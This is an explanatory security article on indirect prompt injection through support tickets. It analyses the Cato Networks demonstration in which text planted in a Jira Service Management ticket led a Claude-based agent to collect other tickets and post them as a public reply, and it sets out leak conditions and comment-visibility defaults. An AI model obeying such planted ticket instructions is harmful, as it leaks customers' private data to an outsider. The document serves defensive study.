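# Support tickets as a channel for stealing data through AI agents

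## What is a round trip through a support ticket, and what must be in place for it to work?

A round trip through a support ticket is a way of stealing data from an organisation that uses AI agents in its customer support. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to search tickets or post comments. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions for such an agent. When the agent later reads the ticket for a member of staff, it follows the instructions, looks up data that the outsider has no right to see, and posts it as a reply on the same ticket, where the outsider reads it. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated this attack against a product of the software company Atlassian in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

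### The service desk

A service desk is software, such as Zendesk, ServiceNow or Atlassian's Jira Service Management, that receives requests for help and tracks each one as a ticket. The person who files a ticket is its requester, who can be an employee or a customer. Requesters usually use a portal, a website where they submit requests and follow their progress. According to Atlassian's *Getting started with Jira Service Management*, requesters don't need a licence, and an organisation can have unlimited requesters and requests free of charge.

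New tickets collect in queues, where support engineers, the human employees who answer them, pick up their work. The industry often calls these employees "agents", which makes a lot of writing about AI in support confusing. A support engineer can typically see a whole queue. Atlassian's *Jira Service Management common requests/issues* explains that the portal shows requesters only the tickets they created and the ones that others shared with them.

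Support engineers can write two kinds of comment on a ticket: public replies, which the requester can read, and internal notes, which only staff can read. A sentence that is harmless in an internal note can therefore be a data breach if posted as a public reply. Jira Service Management has a separate button for each, "Reply to customer" and "Add internal note", according to Atlassian's *Work with customers on requests in Jira Service Management*.

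### What the AI agent does

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents run. A program sends the language model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools and their parameters. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a structured request to call a tool with specific arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model has no direct access to the ticket database, so the program can refuse any call.

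The useful tools for support work are those that read a ticket, search for other tickets and post a comment. A common way to supply them is an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. Atlassian released its own MCP server in May 2025. Once the support engineer authorises the connection, the AI agent works with her permissions. Atlassian promises that the server "never grants access beyond what the user already has". That rule is sensible, but a round trip uses only access the engineer already has.

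The weak point is that the program turns the whole message history into a single string before every query to the model. The program keeps a record of whether each message came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes what happens to the messages in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and a marker that identifies a passage as ticket content is just more tokens in that sequence. Training can make a model less likely to act on text that follows such a marker, but nothing in the mechanism prevents it.

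Tickets make this worse because they are supposed to contain requests. "Please tell me when my order ships" is an instruction from an outsider, and support staff are supposed to act on it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a recipe website. If a user asks an AI agent to follow a recipe, "bake at 350°F" is a legitimate instruction from an unauthenticated source. The paper therefore defines indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from a source without authority and leads to an action that does not serve the task the user set. Under this definition, you cannot identify an injection from the text of the ticket without also knowing what the support engineer asked for.

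### A worked example: tickets T1 and T2

Suppose an outsider files ticket T1, which describes an ordinary login problem but also contains a request that any AI agent reading it include details from other customers' tickets in the reply. Some weeks earlier, another customer filed ticket T2, which contains her home address and account number. A support engineer picks T1 from the queue and asks her AI agent to summarise it.

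If the planted passage works, the AI agent makes three tool calls. The tool names here are generic; in Atlassian's server, for instance, the tool that fetches a ticket is getJiraIssue.

| Tool call | What the service desk checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket(T1)` | May this support engineer read T1? | Yes |
| `search_tickets(...)`, which returns T2 | May this support engineer read T2? | Yes |
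| `add_comment(T1, ...)`, a public reply with the address and account number | May this support engineer comment on T1? | Yes |

The support engineer's request needed only the `read_ticket` call. The planted passage caused the other two. All three calls still correctly pass the permission checks, because the AI agent has the engineer's permissions, and she needs to be able to search old tickets and reply to new ones to do her job.

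Nothing checks whether text from T2 may move to T1. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) state the general principle that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. The support engineer has separate rights to read T2 and to write on T1. Together they look like a right to copy text from T2 to T1, which nobody meant to give her.

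*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers tend to confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an AI agent has, while per-call authorisation determines whether a specific call may go ahead with its argument values. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building AI agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three gate tools by default, but none checks argument values by default to block any call that a policy doesn't allow.

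In his main example, an attacker steers a payment assistant into changing a payout account. A list of verified accounts catches this, because the attacker's account is not on it. But I don't think the same kind of list would catch the T1 reply.

The destination in that call is T1, the ticket the support engineer is working on, so any sensible list of approved destinations would include it. The problem is in the comment's free text.

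### The leak condition

Data leaks when it is written to a ticket that someone not allowed to see the data can read, whether or not anyone intended the leak. Let R(t) be the set of people who can read ticket t, and A(d) the set of people allowed to read data d. Writing d to t is safe exactly when R(t) ⊆ A(d).

This is the reverse of Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule, which permits a tool call to send information through a channel only if all readers of the channel may read that information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the same rule "permitted flow".

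For the running example, let d be the address and account number from T2:

- R(T1) = {outsider, staff}
- A(d) = {other customer, staff}

The outsider is in R(T1) but not in A(d), so the public reply leaks d. If the AI agent had posted the same details on T2, nothing would have leaked, because the readers of T2 are exactly the people allowed to read d. An internal note on T1 would also be safe, because only staff can read it. So for comments, R(t) has to mean the people who can read that kind of comment on t.

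AI agents often paraphrase and combine what they read, so the condition also has to cover derived text. Costa and colleagues intersect the sets of permitted readers, so only people who may read all of the inputs may read the output. Suppose the AI agent writes a paragraph comparing the two tickets. The outsider and staff may read T1, and the other customer and staff may read T2, so only staff may read the paragraph. Posting it as a public reply on either ticket would be a leak. The rule is deliberately cautious and applies the same restriction to a sentence like "both customers have trouble logging in", which gives away very little.

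The condition can be met without an attacker or injected instructions. If the AI agent mixed up two customers and posted T2's details on T1, that would be the same leak, and Costa and colleagues note that a model's own mistakes can have consequences like those of an attack. An injection can also succeed without leaking anything, for example by making the AI agent change a ticket's priority. A round trip happens when an injection causes a leak back to the person who planted it.

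### The AI agent as a confused deputy

An old name in computer security for a program that misuses its authority like this is a "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's team gave the compiler a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

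Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. In the ticket example, the outsider is not allowed to read T2 but the AI agent is, and the agent ends up using its permission for the outsider. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who steer shopping recommendations, but its principle also applies well to tickets: permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct the AI agent that reads it.

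The analogy is not exact, because the Tymshare user ran the compiler himself, while an honest support engineer, not the outsider, runs the AI agent. The hostile request arrives inside the material she wants summarised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the differences from the operating-system case, and also notes that a language model's choice of action is probabilistic.

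Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy does, for a user who gets an AI agent to fetch something that the user isn't allowed to access, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary. T1 does not fit that definition, because the user is the support engineer and she is allowed to read T2. Under their framework, it would be indirect prompt injection combined with a failure of "data isolation", their term for requiring that information flows respect permission boundaries. Hardy's broader idea is more useful for tickets because it draws attention to the outsider, the only person who gains access to anything.

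One of Tymshare's repairs was a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use. A similar repair to `search_tickets` would run the search with the permissions of whoever wrote the instruction. Here that is the outsider, so the search would not return T2. But the program would have to know who wrote the instruction that led to the call. Siu and colleagues define a function that supplies this information, and say explicitly that it is an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

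### Five conditions, and the lethal trifecta

For a round trip to be possible, all of the following must hold:

1. An outsider can write text into a ticket.
2. An AI agent reads that ticket.
3. The AI agent can reach data that the outsider may not read.
4. The AI agent can write to the ticket.
5. The outsider can read what it writes there.

The loop fails if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, an AI agent that can open only T1 has no data to leak, and one that can write only internal notes leaves the data where the outsider cannot see it. Even when all the conditions hold, the attack works only if the model follows the planted instructions on that occasion. Something must also start the AI agent. In the running example, a person does this, but Waizel and colleagues point out that a bot or an automated integration could too.

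The list is a more detailed version of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination in one AI agent of exposure to untrusted content (conditions 1 and 2), access to private data (condition 3), and the ability to communicate externally (conditions 4 and 5). People often assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect a tool that reads their email to another that can reach the web. With tickets, one tool can be enough. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Willison, 2025), a short comment on the Cato Networks demonstration of the same title by Waizel and colleagues, observes that Atlassian's MCP server provided all three parts by itself.

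Splitting external communication into two conditions is useful because "external" can mislead. A comment on the organisation's own service desk is external because an outsider can read it, even though it looks like an internal write. An administrator checking whether an AI agent can send data outside might look for email and web access, find neither, and conclude that it cannot.

This also distinguishes a round trip from most other data theft through AI agents. The exits in Willison's general account include a request to a web address, an image that loads from one, and a link for the user to click. Each sends the data to a place that the attacker controls, so the attacker has to run a server or have some other means of collecting it. In a round trip, the data leaves through the same ticket that brought in the planted text. The organisation's own service desk stores the stolen data and displays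 it to the outsider, who only needs to be able to file a ticket and read the replies. The planted text does not have to name another destination, since the AI agent already has the right ticket open. One drawback for the outsider is that support staff who go back to T1 can also see the AI agent's public reply.

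## What did the June 2025 demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server show?

On 19 June 2025, the month after Atlassian released its MCP server, the network security company Cato Networks published a working attack on it. Waizel and colleagues, of Cato's research team, planted instructions in a support ticket and got an AI agent to copy data from the service desk into that same ticket. This showed that, in a commercial product with a well-known model, one ticket can both deliver an attacker's instructions and return the stolen data. Cato's post gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so readers cannot tell from it how often the attack works.

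### The set-up and the steps

In the demonstration, the tickets were in Jira Service Management, and a model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family used the tools of Atlassian's MCP server on behalf of a support engineer. This was an ordinary combination. In its launch post for the server, Atlassian named Anthropic as its first official partner and told customers that they could work directly from Claude with their data in Jira and Confluence, its product for internal documents.

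Cato describes the attack only in outline. There is a fuller list of steps in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes the demonstration as a case study. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

1. The researchers, playing the outsider, wrote a ticket that asked for the details of all other tickets in a reply to this one.
2. They filed it through the service desk's portal.
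3. A support engineer picked up the ticket as part of her normal work and asked Claude to help with it.
4. Claude followed the planted text and used the MCP server's tools to collect the other tickets.
5. Claude then used another of the server's tools to post the details as a reply.
6. The reply appeared on the portal, where the researchers could read it.

This is the T1 and T2 example on a larger scale, since the planted instructions were to retrieve all the other tickets instead of one customer's details. The attack can expose only what the support engineer can see. Neither account reports how many tickets were extracted or whether Claude copied them completely. The same server also reaches Confluence, but Cato mentions only data from Jira Service Management, so the demonstration is not evidence that an outsider can extract Confluence documents this way.

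The attacker had no login for the MCP server and, as Cato stresses, never accessed it directly. All the calls came from a support engineer's AI agent, and the engineer was entitled to make them, so stricter login rules would not have stopped the attack. Waizel and colleagues call the engineer a "proxy" for the attacker.

Cato's conclusion that attackers can gain privileged access "without ever authenticating" goes a little too far. The attacker doesn't authenticate to the MCP server, but does have to return to the ticket to read the reply, and Cato describes the attacker as "connected via JSM" (Jira Service Management). Whether that requires an account depends on how the organisation has set up its portal.

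### What Cato showed and what it only described

The post moves quickly between the demonstration and claims about what else an attacker could do. The table separates them.

| Claim in Cato's post | Basis |
|---|---|
| An outsider's ticket can steer a support engineer's AI agent | Demonstrated |
| The AI agent can reach service desk data that the outsider may not see | Demonstrated |
| The data can come back in the same ticket | Demonstrated |
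| A bot or an automated integration could take the engineer's place | Stated, without a test |
| The attacker could alter internal data as well as steal it | Stated, without a test |
| Many companies' portals are potential targets | A web search that found portals |
| An attacker could use a partner's account to spread a malicious link | Hypothetical story |
| Products from other vendors have the same problem | General argument |

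The web search found organisations with an Atlassian service portal, but it couldn't show which of them use an AI agent to read the tickets. The attack requires both, so the search doesn't show how many organisations are vulnerable.

In the hypothetical story, "Company A" takes enhancement requests from a partner through its service desk. An attacker takes over the partner's email account and files a request containing planted instructions. Later, a product manager uses an AI agent to reply to the request automatically, and the agent also adds a comment to every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. A quality assurance engineer opens the page, malware downloads in the background, and the attacker uses her credentials to move through the company's network.

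Nobody carried out this attack. It also differs from a round trip, because the stolen data would leave through the malware rather than the ticket, and the AI agent would only distribute the link. That an agent would do this is fairly believable, since the demonstration had already shown one posting a comment for an outsider, though on one ticket rather than hundreds. Cato doesn't fully explain how the link would install the malware. Opening a web page does not normally install software on an up-to-date computer, so the attacker would need a browser flaw or some further trick.

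### Details missing from the post

The missing success rate matters because a language model can respond differently to the same ticket on different runs. A reader can't tell from one successful run whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in fifty. Cato also doesn't report any failed attempts, so a reader can't tell how much rewording the ticket needed before Claude complied.

In its post, Cato doesn't say which version of Claude Sonnet it used, and a result for one version may not hold for another. Cato also calls the model an "MCP tool", which is confusing because the model calls the tools. Another program must have run the model and connected it to Atlassian's server. Infosecurity Magazine, which received the research before publication, mentions Claude Desktop as an example of such a program but does not report which one Cato used.

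That matters because this program, the MCP client, decides whether to ask the user before it carries out a tool call. Cato doesn't say whether the support engineer approved the calls by hand. It writes that the ticket activated the attack "automatically" and that the engineer executed the instructions "unknowingly". This could mean that the client ran every call without asking, in which case the demonstration doesn't show whether approval would have helped. It could also mean that the client showed a request to post a comment and the engineer clicked "allow" without reading it.

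Even the second possibility would be weak evidence about approval, because whoever played the support engineer was presumably part of the research team and wanted the attack to succeed. An engineer unaware of the attack might be more careful, or might click faster after handling dozens of tickets that day.

It is also unclear what the engineer asked for. Cato gives summarising a ticket as an example of an action that can set off the attack, while MITRE writes that she used Claude to help resolve the ticket. If she asked for a summary, posting any comment goes beyond the task, and a client could in principle refuse it for that reason. If she asked the AI agent to resolve the ticket, the attack is much harder to catch, because she would expect a reply to the requester and only the text inside it is wrong.

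Cato doesn't say whose service desk it used, but it most likely attacked its own, filled with test data. MITRE's entry says the researchers filed their ticket on the public portal of a "victim" they had found during reconnaissance, which, read literally, would mean that a security company took support tickets from a real organisation. This wording is probably an effect of the catalogue's format, which describes every case as an attacker's steps against a target. The entry's only reference is Cato's post, which mentions no such organisation. MITRE also classifies the case as an "Exercise", whereas it uses "Incident" for attacks by actual criminals, such as a poisoned software package that copied its users' emails to an attacker.

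MITRE created the catalogue entry in November 2025. The entry makes the demonstration easier to find and cite, but it is not a replication, and nothing in it indicates that MITRE ran the attack.

### "Living off AI"

Waizel and colleagues presented the technique as a new class of risk and named it "Living off AI", without explaining the name. PointGuard AI, a company that sells AI security software, connects it to "living off the land", a term for attackers who use an organisation's legitimate tools instead of bringing in malware. The comparison partly fits, because the outsider supplies only text and the organisation's AI agent carries out the attack. But an attacker who lives off the land has usually broken in already, whereas here the outsider only needs a form that the organisation wants people to fill in.

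The claim that the attack was new is weaker, because the mechanism is ordinary indirect prompt injection. Willison opened his comment on the demonstration with "Stop me if you've heard this one before" and called it a classic case of the lethal trifecta. Cato added a convincing setting, since a support queue exists to receive text from strangers, and a way to get data out without the attacker running a server.

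According to Cato, the risk applies to any environment where AI executes untrusted input "without prompt isolation or context control". The post doesn't define either term, so the claim is hard to test. The planted text and the engineer's request reach the model in one sequence of tokens, so no simple setting can isolate them, though Cato's wording suggests one could.

Cato has a commercial interest, since the same post recommends its own product, which lets customers inspect and control the use of AI tools on their network. The suggested rule blocks, or raises an alert about, any remote MCP call that creates, adds or edits something. Blocking these calls would have stopped the write-back in the demonstration, but it would also stop every legitimate reply that an AI agent tries to post. An alert would tell someone about the comment but leave it where the outsider can read it.

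Cato's commercial interest doesn't make the demonstration less credible. The steps follow from how the products work, and Willison, who has no stake in Cato's sales, found the attack unsurprising. The interest is a reason for more caution about the broad claims around the demonstration, especially "new" and "any environment".

### The replies

Waizel and colleagues at Cato blame a design pattern rather than Atlassian for the risk, which they write "is not about a specific vendor." In this pattern, an AI agent with internal permissions receives text from outside that nobody has checked. The researchers expect that many companies are adopting similar designs.

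Atlassian does not seem to have commented publicly on the demonstration. Infosecurity Magazine quotes nobody from the company, and Willison wrote on the day of publication that he wasn't sure whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. Cato's post doesn't mention reporting the problem to Atlassian beforehand.

Atlassian's closest thing to a reply is an undated note to customers, in which it calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and describes its server as a way for customers to experiment with a new technology. Atlassian doesn't name Cato or mention support tickets in the note, so it's unclear whether it was responding to the demonstration. It does concede the central point, that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and can mistake a command planted in a document or web page for one from the user.

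Prompt injection is one of four risks in the note. The other three are a malicious MCP server, a server that turns malicious after the customer has come to trust it, and a tool with a deceptively similar name. Those three all involve connecting the AI agent to a server or tool that shouldn't be trusted. In Cato's demonstration, the support engineer connected the agent to Atlassian's genuine server, and the hostile text arrived through the service desk.

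Atlassian recommends four precautions, and they help to different degrees against this attack:

- **Least privilege**, giving the AI agent only the access and tools that it needs, would limit the damage, but many support teams want an AI agent precisely because it can search old tickets and draft replies.
- **Human review** means that a person approves any action that changes data. This applies directly to the write-back, since posting a comment changes the ticket. It does not apply to the search, because reading changes nothing.
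- **Supply-chain controls**, such as vetting the source of every tool, would have made no difference. The tools were genuine.
- **Audit and monitoring** could reveal the leak afterwards. By then the outsider may have read the reply.

All four require the customer to do the work. Atlassian has since given administrators more tools, including some control over which AI clients may connect, according to its announcement of the server's general release.

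### Is it a vulnerability in Atlassian's server?

Some coverage described the demonstration inaccurately. Infosecurity Magazine's headline said it exploited "Atlassian's AI Agent Protocol", but the protocol comes from Anthropic, and Atlassian only built a server for it. The magazine also wrote that the attacker ends up "gaining full access", while Cato's post says "privileged access". "Full" is wrong unless the support engineer is an administrator, because the AI agent has only the engineer's permissions.

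A vulnerability usually means a defect in a particular piece of software, which the developer can fix in a new version. For example, two days before Cato's post, Asana announced a bug in its own MCP server that had exposed customers' data to other organisations. Another example is a flaw in *mcp-atlassian*, a program by a developer called sooperset that is separate from Atlassian's server despite the similar name. That flaw has a CVE number, an identifier in the public list of known software flaws, and a page about it from the security scanning company Pentest-Tools.com links to a code change and a new release.

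Atlassian has had a flaw of this kind too, in its AI assistant, Rovo. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, the security company Varonis found in 2026 that a link could fill in Rovo's chat box with an attacker's instructions. One click by a logged-in user started the attack, and Rovo's web research feature could then send company data out. Varonis reported the flaw and Atlassian fixed it. An engineer can find and change the code that lets a link fill in a chat box without warning.

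It is hard to find anything similar in Cato's demonstration. The server allowed only calls that the support engineer was entitled to make, and it was Anthropic's model that followed the outsider's instructions. Cato, Infosecurity Magazine and MITRE give no CVE number for it, and MITRE's entry records no response from Atlassian, although its entries on other demonstrations often include one from the vendor. That absence is only weak evidence, because a company can change a service it hosts itself without announcing a numbered flaw.

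But "customer-elected action" understates Atlassian's responsibility. Customers choose whether to connect an AI agent, but Atlassian designed a server that supplies the whole trifecta by itself, and promised in its launch post to keep data "within permissioned boundaries". That promise holds for each individual call, but not for the boundary between staff and outsiders, which is probably the one customers had in mind.

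Willison's description is the better one. He considers any MCP server that combines the three parts of the trifecta "insecure by design", so he finds it hard to see what Atlassian could fix. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and a repair would have to remove something from the product or add a human check. He suggests preventing the server from posting replies that an attacker could see unless a human confirms them first. Atlassian could do that without waiting for Anthropic to train a model that ignores planted instructions, because Atlassian controls the tool that posts the comment.

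## Why can the outsider read what the AI agent writes?

The outsider can read the AI agent's comment because Jira treats a comment from a program as a public reply unless the program marks it as an internal note. According to users, Atlassian's MCP server gave AI agents no way to do this, at least until June 2026. The planted text therefore didn't have to specify a public reply.

### Who can read a comment

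A public reply often reaches more people than the one who filed the ticket. *Commenting on Service Management issues using JEMH* (2019), a guide from The Plugin People, a company that makes Jira add-ons, lists three places on a ticket where customers can appear. The reporter field names the person who filed the ticket, the request participants are people added later, and the organisations are groups of customers who share it.

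So in the leak condition, a public reply on ticket t has these readers:

R(t) = reporter ∪ participants ∪ members of the organisations ∪ staff

In the example of tickets T1 and T2, posting the other customer's home address on her own ticket, T2, is safe only if no other customer can read that ticket. If she shares T2 with her employer's organisation, a public reply there shows her address to her colleagues. The attacker doesn't have to be the reporter of T1, because a participant can also read the reply on T1.

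### Two interfaces for posting comments

Other software posts comments through an interface (API), a set of commands that Atlassian publishes for programs. Jira has two that matter here.

The general interface works for every kind of Jira ticket, including those of software teams that have no customers. According to Atlassian's *Issue comments*, its command for adding a comment accepts the text, an optional restriction to a group or role, and "properties", which are extra data attached to the comment. The command has no dedicated setting for making a comment public or internal.

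The service desk interface is specific to Jira Service Management, and its comment command takes a true-or-false value called `public`. Data Center, the edition of Jira that customers run on their own servers, has a similar programming interface. Atlassian's *Interface ServiceDeskCommentCreateParameters* lists visibility as a required parameter in that interface, so a developer has to set it.

Jira records whether a comment is visible to customers in a field called `jsdPublic`, and comments created through the general interface take the field's default value. pub.dev's *jsdPublic property*, a reference page for a software library that connects to Jira, states that the field "defaults to true when comments are created in the Jira Cloud Platform". Docs.rs' *jira_v3_openapi 1.6.1* has the same wording for a different library, which suggests that both copied it from Atlassian's specification.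 Both pages direct developers to the service desk interface if they want the value to be false.

Developers have run into this before. According to an unresolved suggestion in Atlassian's issue tracker, the general interface returns `jsdPublic` but doesn't let a program set it. The suggestion grew out of a bug report that setting the field to false "does not hide comment in Service Desk projects". The developer then believes the comment is private while the requester can read it.

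Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment*, a support article for Data Center, shows a partial exception. Jira's own web pages post internal notes through the general interface by attaching a property called `sd.public.comment`, which marks the comment as internal. The cloud edition's general interface also accepts properties, so the same method may work there, but the description of `jsdPublic` doesn't mention it. A user in *How Can We Add Comment Using Edit Endpoint* tried the property while adding a comment through a ticket edit and couldn't make the comment internal.

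An older bug report in Atlassian's tracker describes the opposite default. Add-on comments that lacked `sd.public.comment` appeared as internal, and the person who filed the report wanted Jira to treat them as public. Atlassian closed it as "Answered". The report has no date, but it uses the product's former name, JIRA Service Desk.

The evidence indicates that the current cloud product makes comments public by default. This is supported by the description of `jsdPublic`, the user reports below, and Cato's demonstration, in which the reply appeared on the portal. Under the old behaviour, an AI agent's comment would stay hidden from the outsider unless the program marked it as public. That was inconvenient for makers of add-ons, but it was the safer way to handle a missing setting.

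### Why a group or role restriction is not an internal note

The general interface has a `visibility` setting, which is easy to mistake for the missing switch. It limits which Jira users can see a comment, according to Atlassian's *Restrict the comment visibility in a team managed project*. A manager might use it to write a comment that only administrators can read.

This is separate from the choice between public and internal, and both can apply to one comment. In a feature request, Harwood, in *Customizable Internal Comment Privacy*, notes that since June 2024 support engineers using the cloud edition have been able to limit an internal note to a particular role or group. That gives four combinations:

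| | No group or role restriction | Restricted to administrators |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** (`jsdPublic` is true) | Requester and staff can read it | Unclear: users report that Jira still treats it as public |
| **Internal** (`jsdPublic` is false) | Staff can read it | Only administrators can read it |

The unclear combination matters because it is the closest a program can get to an internal note with the general interface's documented settings. The user who tried to add a comment through a ticket edit found that `visibility` had an effect but didn't make the comment internal. None of the users who discuss this describes logging in as the requester to check what the portal shows, so an organisation should do that test before relying on a role restriction.

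### What users report about Atlassian's comment tool

Dejan (2026), a user of Atlassian's official MCP server, reported in *MCP Server for JSM* that every comment his team's AI agent wrote went to the customer as a public reply and triggered an email. The team was building the agent to monitor incoming tickets, sort them and write the first responses. Dejan also wanted it to leave notes for colleagues, such as a suspicion that a ticket was a known bug, but found no way to do it. Another user replied the same day, 6 March 2026, that it wasn't possible and pointed to an open feature request, ECO-1186.

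Dejan was worried about the AI agent's ordinary mistakes and didn't mention prompt injection. But his design nearly meets the conditions for a round trip that needs no support engineer to start the AI agent. Whether it meets them all depends on what other data the agent could reach.

*Claude MCP enhancement*, a post from May, says all comments appeared as public replies because the tool, then called `addCommentToJiraIssue`, simply passed them to the general interface. This happened whatever group or role restriction the AI agent had passed along. The post asks Atlassian to add a `public` setting to the tool and to send internal notes through the service desk interface.

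The post proposed that the new setting default to true. That would let a careful developer write internal notes, but any call that omitted the setting would still produce a public reply. Even a default of false wouldn't be enough to stop an attack if the AI agent could change the setting, because the planted text could include an instruction to reply publicly.

In June, Duong (2026) asked in *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude* whether internal notes had become possible. One user tried it in Claude and concluded that they were still not possible. Another advised letting Claude draft the note, then posting it by hand or through a separate automation.

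These reports all come from users, and nobody from Atlassian confirms them in the threads. They are still fairly convincing, because several people describe the same behaviour and the general interface would produce it by default. Atlassian's *MCP*, an entry in the company's own tracker, adds some indirect support. It notes that the server created tickets through the standard Jira interfaces rather than the service desk's request process, so comments plausibly went the same way.

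A thread from September 2026 seems to contradict them. Nowak (2026), in *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments*, reported that the tool required a group or role for every comment. Placeholder values failed with errors such as "Role with id: -1 does not exist", so the AI agent couldn't post an unrestricted comment.

The contradiction comes mostly from two meanings of "public". Dejan meant that the customer can see the comment, while Nowak meant that it has no group or role restriction. A tool could have both faults, and all its comments would then fall into the unclear combination in the table above.

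Nowak's report is also weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because he had asked his AI agent to describe the fault and pasted in its answer. The person who replied noticed that the pasted description of the tool's inputs didn't mark any of them as required, and advised him to get the original from his client. The AI agent had also offered `jsdPublic: true` as proof that an existing comment was unrestricted, but the same person explained that a comment restricted to a role has the same value.

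Atlassian has since reorganised the tools. Its *Supported tools* catalogue, dated 2 November 2026, lists the comment tool as `addOrEditJiraIssueComment`, in the group of tools that write to Jira, with the description "Add a comment, or edit an existing one." No tool description in the catalogue mentions internal notes. But the catalogue doesn't list each tool's settings, so the comment tool could have an option to make comments public or internal.

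The gap remains even though Atlassian has added service desk tools to the server. The first Jira Service Management tools, in February 2026, covered on-call schedules and alerts (Sharma, *The Atlassian Rovo MCP Server now includes JSM tools!*). On 20 October, Atlassian (2026) announced twelve more in its changelog, for work such as searching requests, creating them and deciding approvals. None of the twelve is for writing comments, and the changelog up to 3 November announces no support for internal notes.

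At least one other company's product has had the same gap. According to *feature request add support for jira internal comments*, a post on the user forum of the AI company Glean, Glean's Jira tools can post only public comments. Customers who want an internal comment have to edit the comment in Jira afterwards.

### People and programs get different defaults

Atlassian takes more care with whether comments are public or internal by default when a person is typing. In February 2025, Atlassian product manager Jehan Gonsalkorale explained why the company had changed one of its comment boxes in *Changes to transition screen comment behaviour in Jira Service Management*. The normal ticket page already defaulted to an internal note, but the box that appears when a support engineer changes a ticket's status defaulted to a public reply. Customers complained that their staff were accidentally sending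 internal comments to requesters, so Atlassian made that box default to an internal note too.

Many other customers then complained that their replies no longer reached requesters. Support engineers thought they had told the requester how the problem was solved, but they had written a note to their colleagues. In July 2025, Atlassian added a setting that lets each organisation choose the default. Gonsalkorale (2025) announced it in *New Jira Service Management settings toggle* and admitted that the earlier change had been a mistake. The University of Waterloo switched back to public replies within days, according to Chauhan (2025) in *Default Comment Changed to “Reply to Customer” on Resolution*.

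Neither default suits everyone. The wrong one can lead to a missed reply or a leak, and a missed reply is usually easier to repair.

Programs had this problem before these reports about AI agents. A user called Greg D replied to Gonsalkorale's February post that he had seen people and apps publish internal notes by mistake when trying to post them through the general interface.

Comments that arrive by email are also public by default, according to a suggestion in Atlassian's tracker. In Data Center, comments that someone adds while approving or declining a request are public by default too, according to Atlassian's *Add the ability to make comments added via approval transition*.

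| How the comment reaches Jira | What happens if nobody chooses |
|---|---|
| A person types it on the ticket page | Internal note, unless the organisation changes the setting |
| A person types it while changing the status | Depends on the organisation's setting |
| A program uses the general interface | Public reply |
| A program uses the Data Center service desk interface | No default: the program must choose |
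| Someone sends it by email | Public reply |
| Someone adds it to an approval decision in Data Center | Public reply |

Other service desks make the same distinction under different names. Zendesk has public replies and internal notes, ServiceNow has additional comments and work notes, and a comment on a Salesforce case can be published to the customer or kept private. In these products too, the default that people see on screen may not apply to a program, so an administrator needs to check which kind of comment the AI agent's tool posts.

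### Emails and other ways to reach the requester

The email that Dejan mentions makes a leak much harder to undo. If it contains the text of the comment, as such emails usually do, the outsider has a second copy of the stolen data in a mailbox that the organisation doesn't control, and deleting the comment doesn't delete that copy. The outsider may not have to return to the portal to read the comment.

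Turning the comment into an internal note afterwards doesn't help either. The Data Center article on customer notifications describes a case where a support engineer posts a public comment by mistake and then makes it internal, but the customer still receives the notification.

This kind of repair can also hide the evidence. If the support engineer changes only the comment's visibility, Jira doesn't mark the comment as edited, and neither the ticket nor Jira's own logs show that it was once public. The web server's access log can show that somebody edited the comment, but not what they changed. An investigator who finds another customer's address in an internal note on T1 therefore can't conclude that the outsider never saw the address.

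Notifications can also leak a real internal note. The same article describes a Data Center bug that affects customers who are both participants in a ticket and "watchers", meaning they have subscribed to updates about it. If an internal note @-mentions such a customer, Jira sends them a notification. This combination is unusual, but it means that restricting AI agents to internal notes isn't a complete defence.

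An AI agent can also reach the requester without posting a new comment. Atlassian's November catalogue includes several tools that could do this:

- **Editing a comment.** The comment tool can also change existing comments. New text in an old public reply would be visible to everyone who can read that reply.
- **Editing a field.** If the portal shows a field to the requester, anything the AI agent writes there is as exposed as a public reply. Atlassian's *JIRA REST API Example* also explains that a program can add a comment as part of a ticket edit. The catalogue doesn't say whether the MCP server's editing tool allows this, so an administrator who blocks only the comment tool should check.
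- **Changing the status.** One tool makes status changes that customers can see. A status such as "Resolved" carries very little information, so this is a poor way to steal an address.
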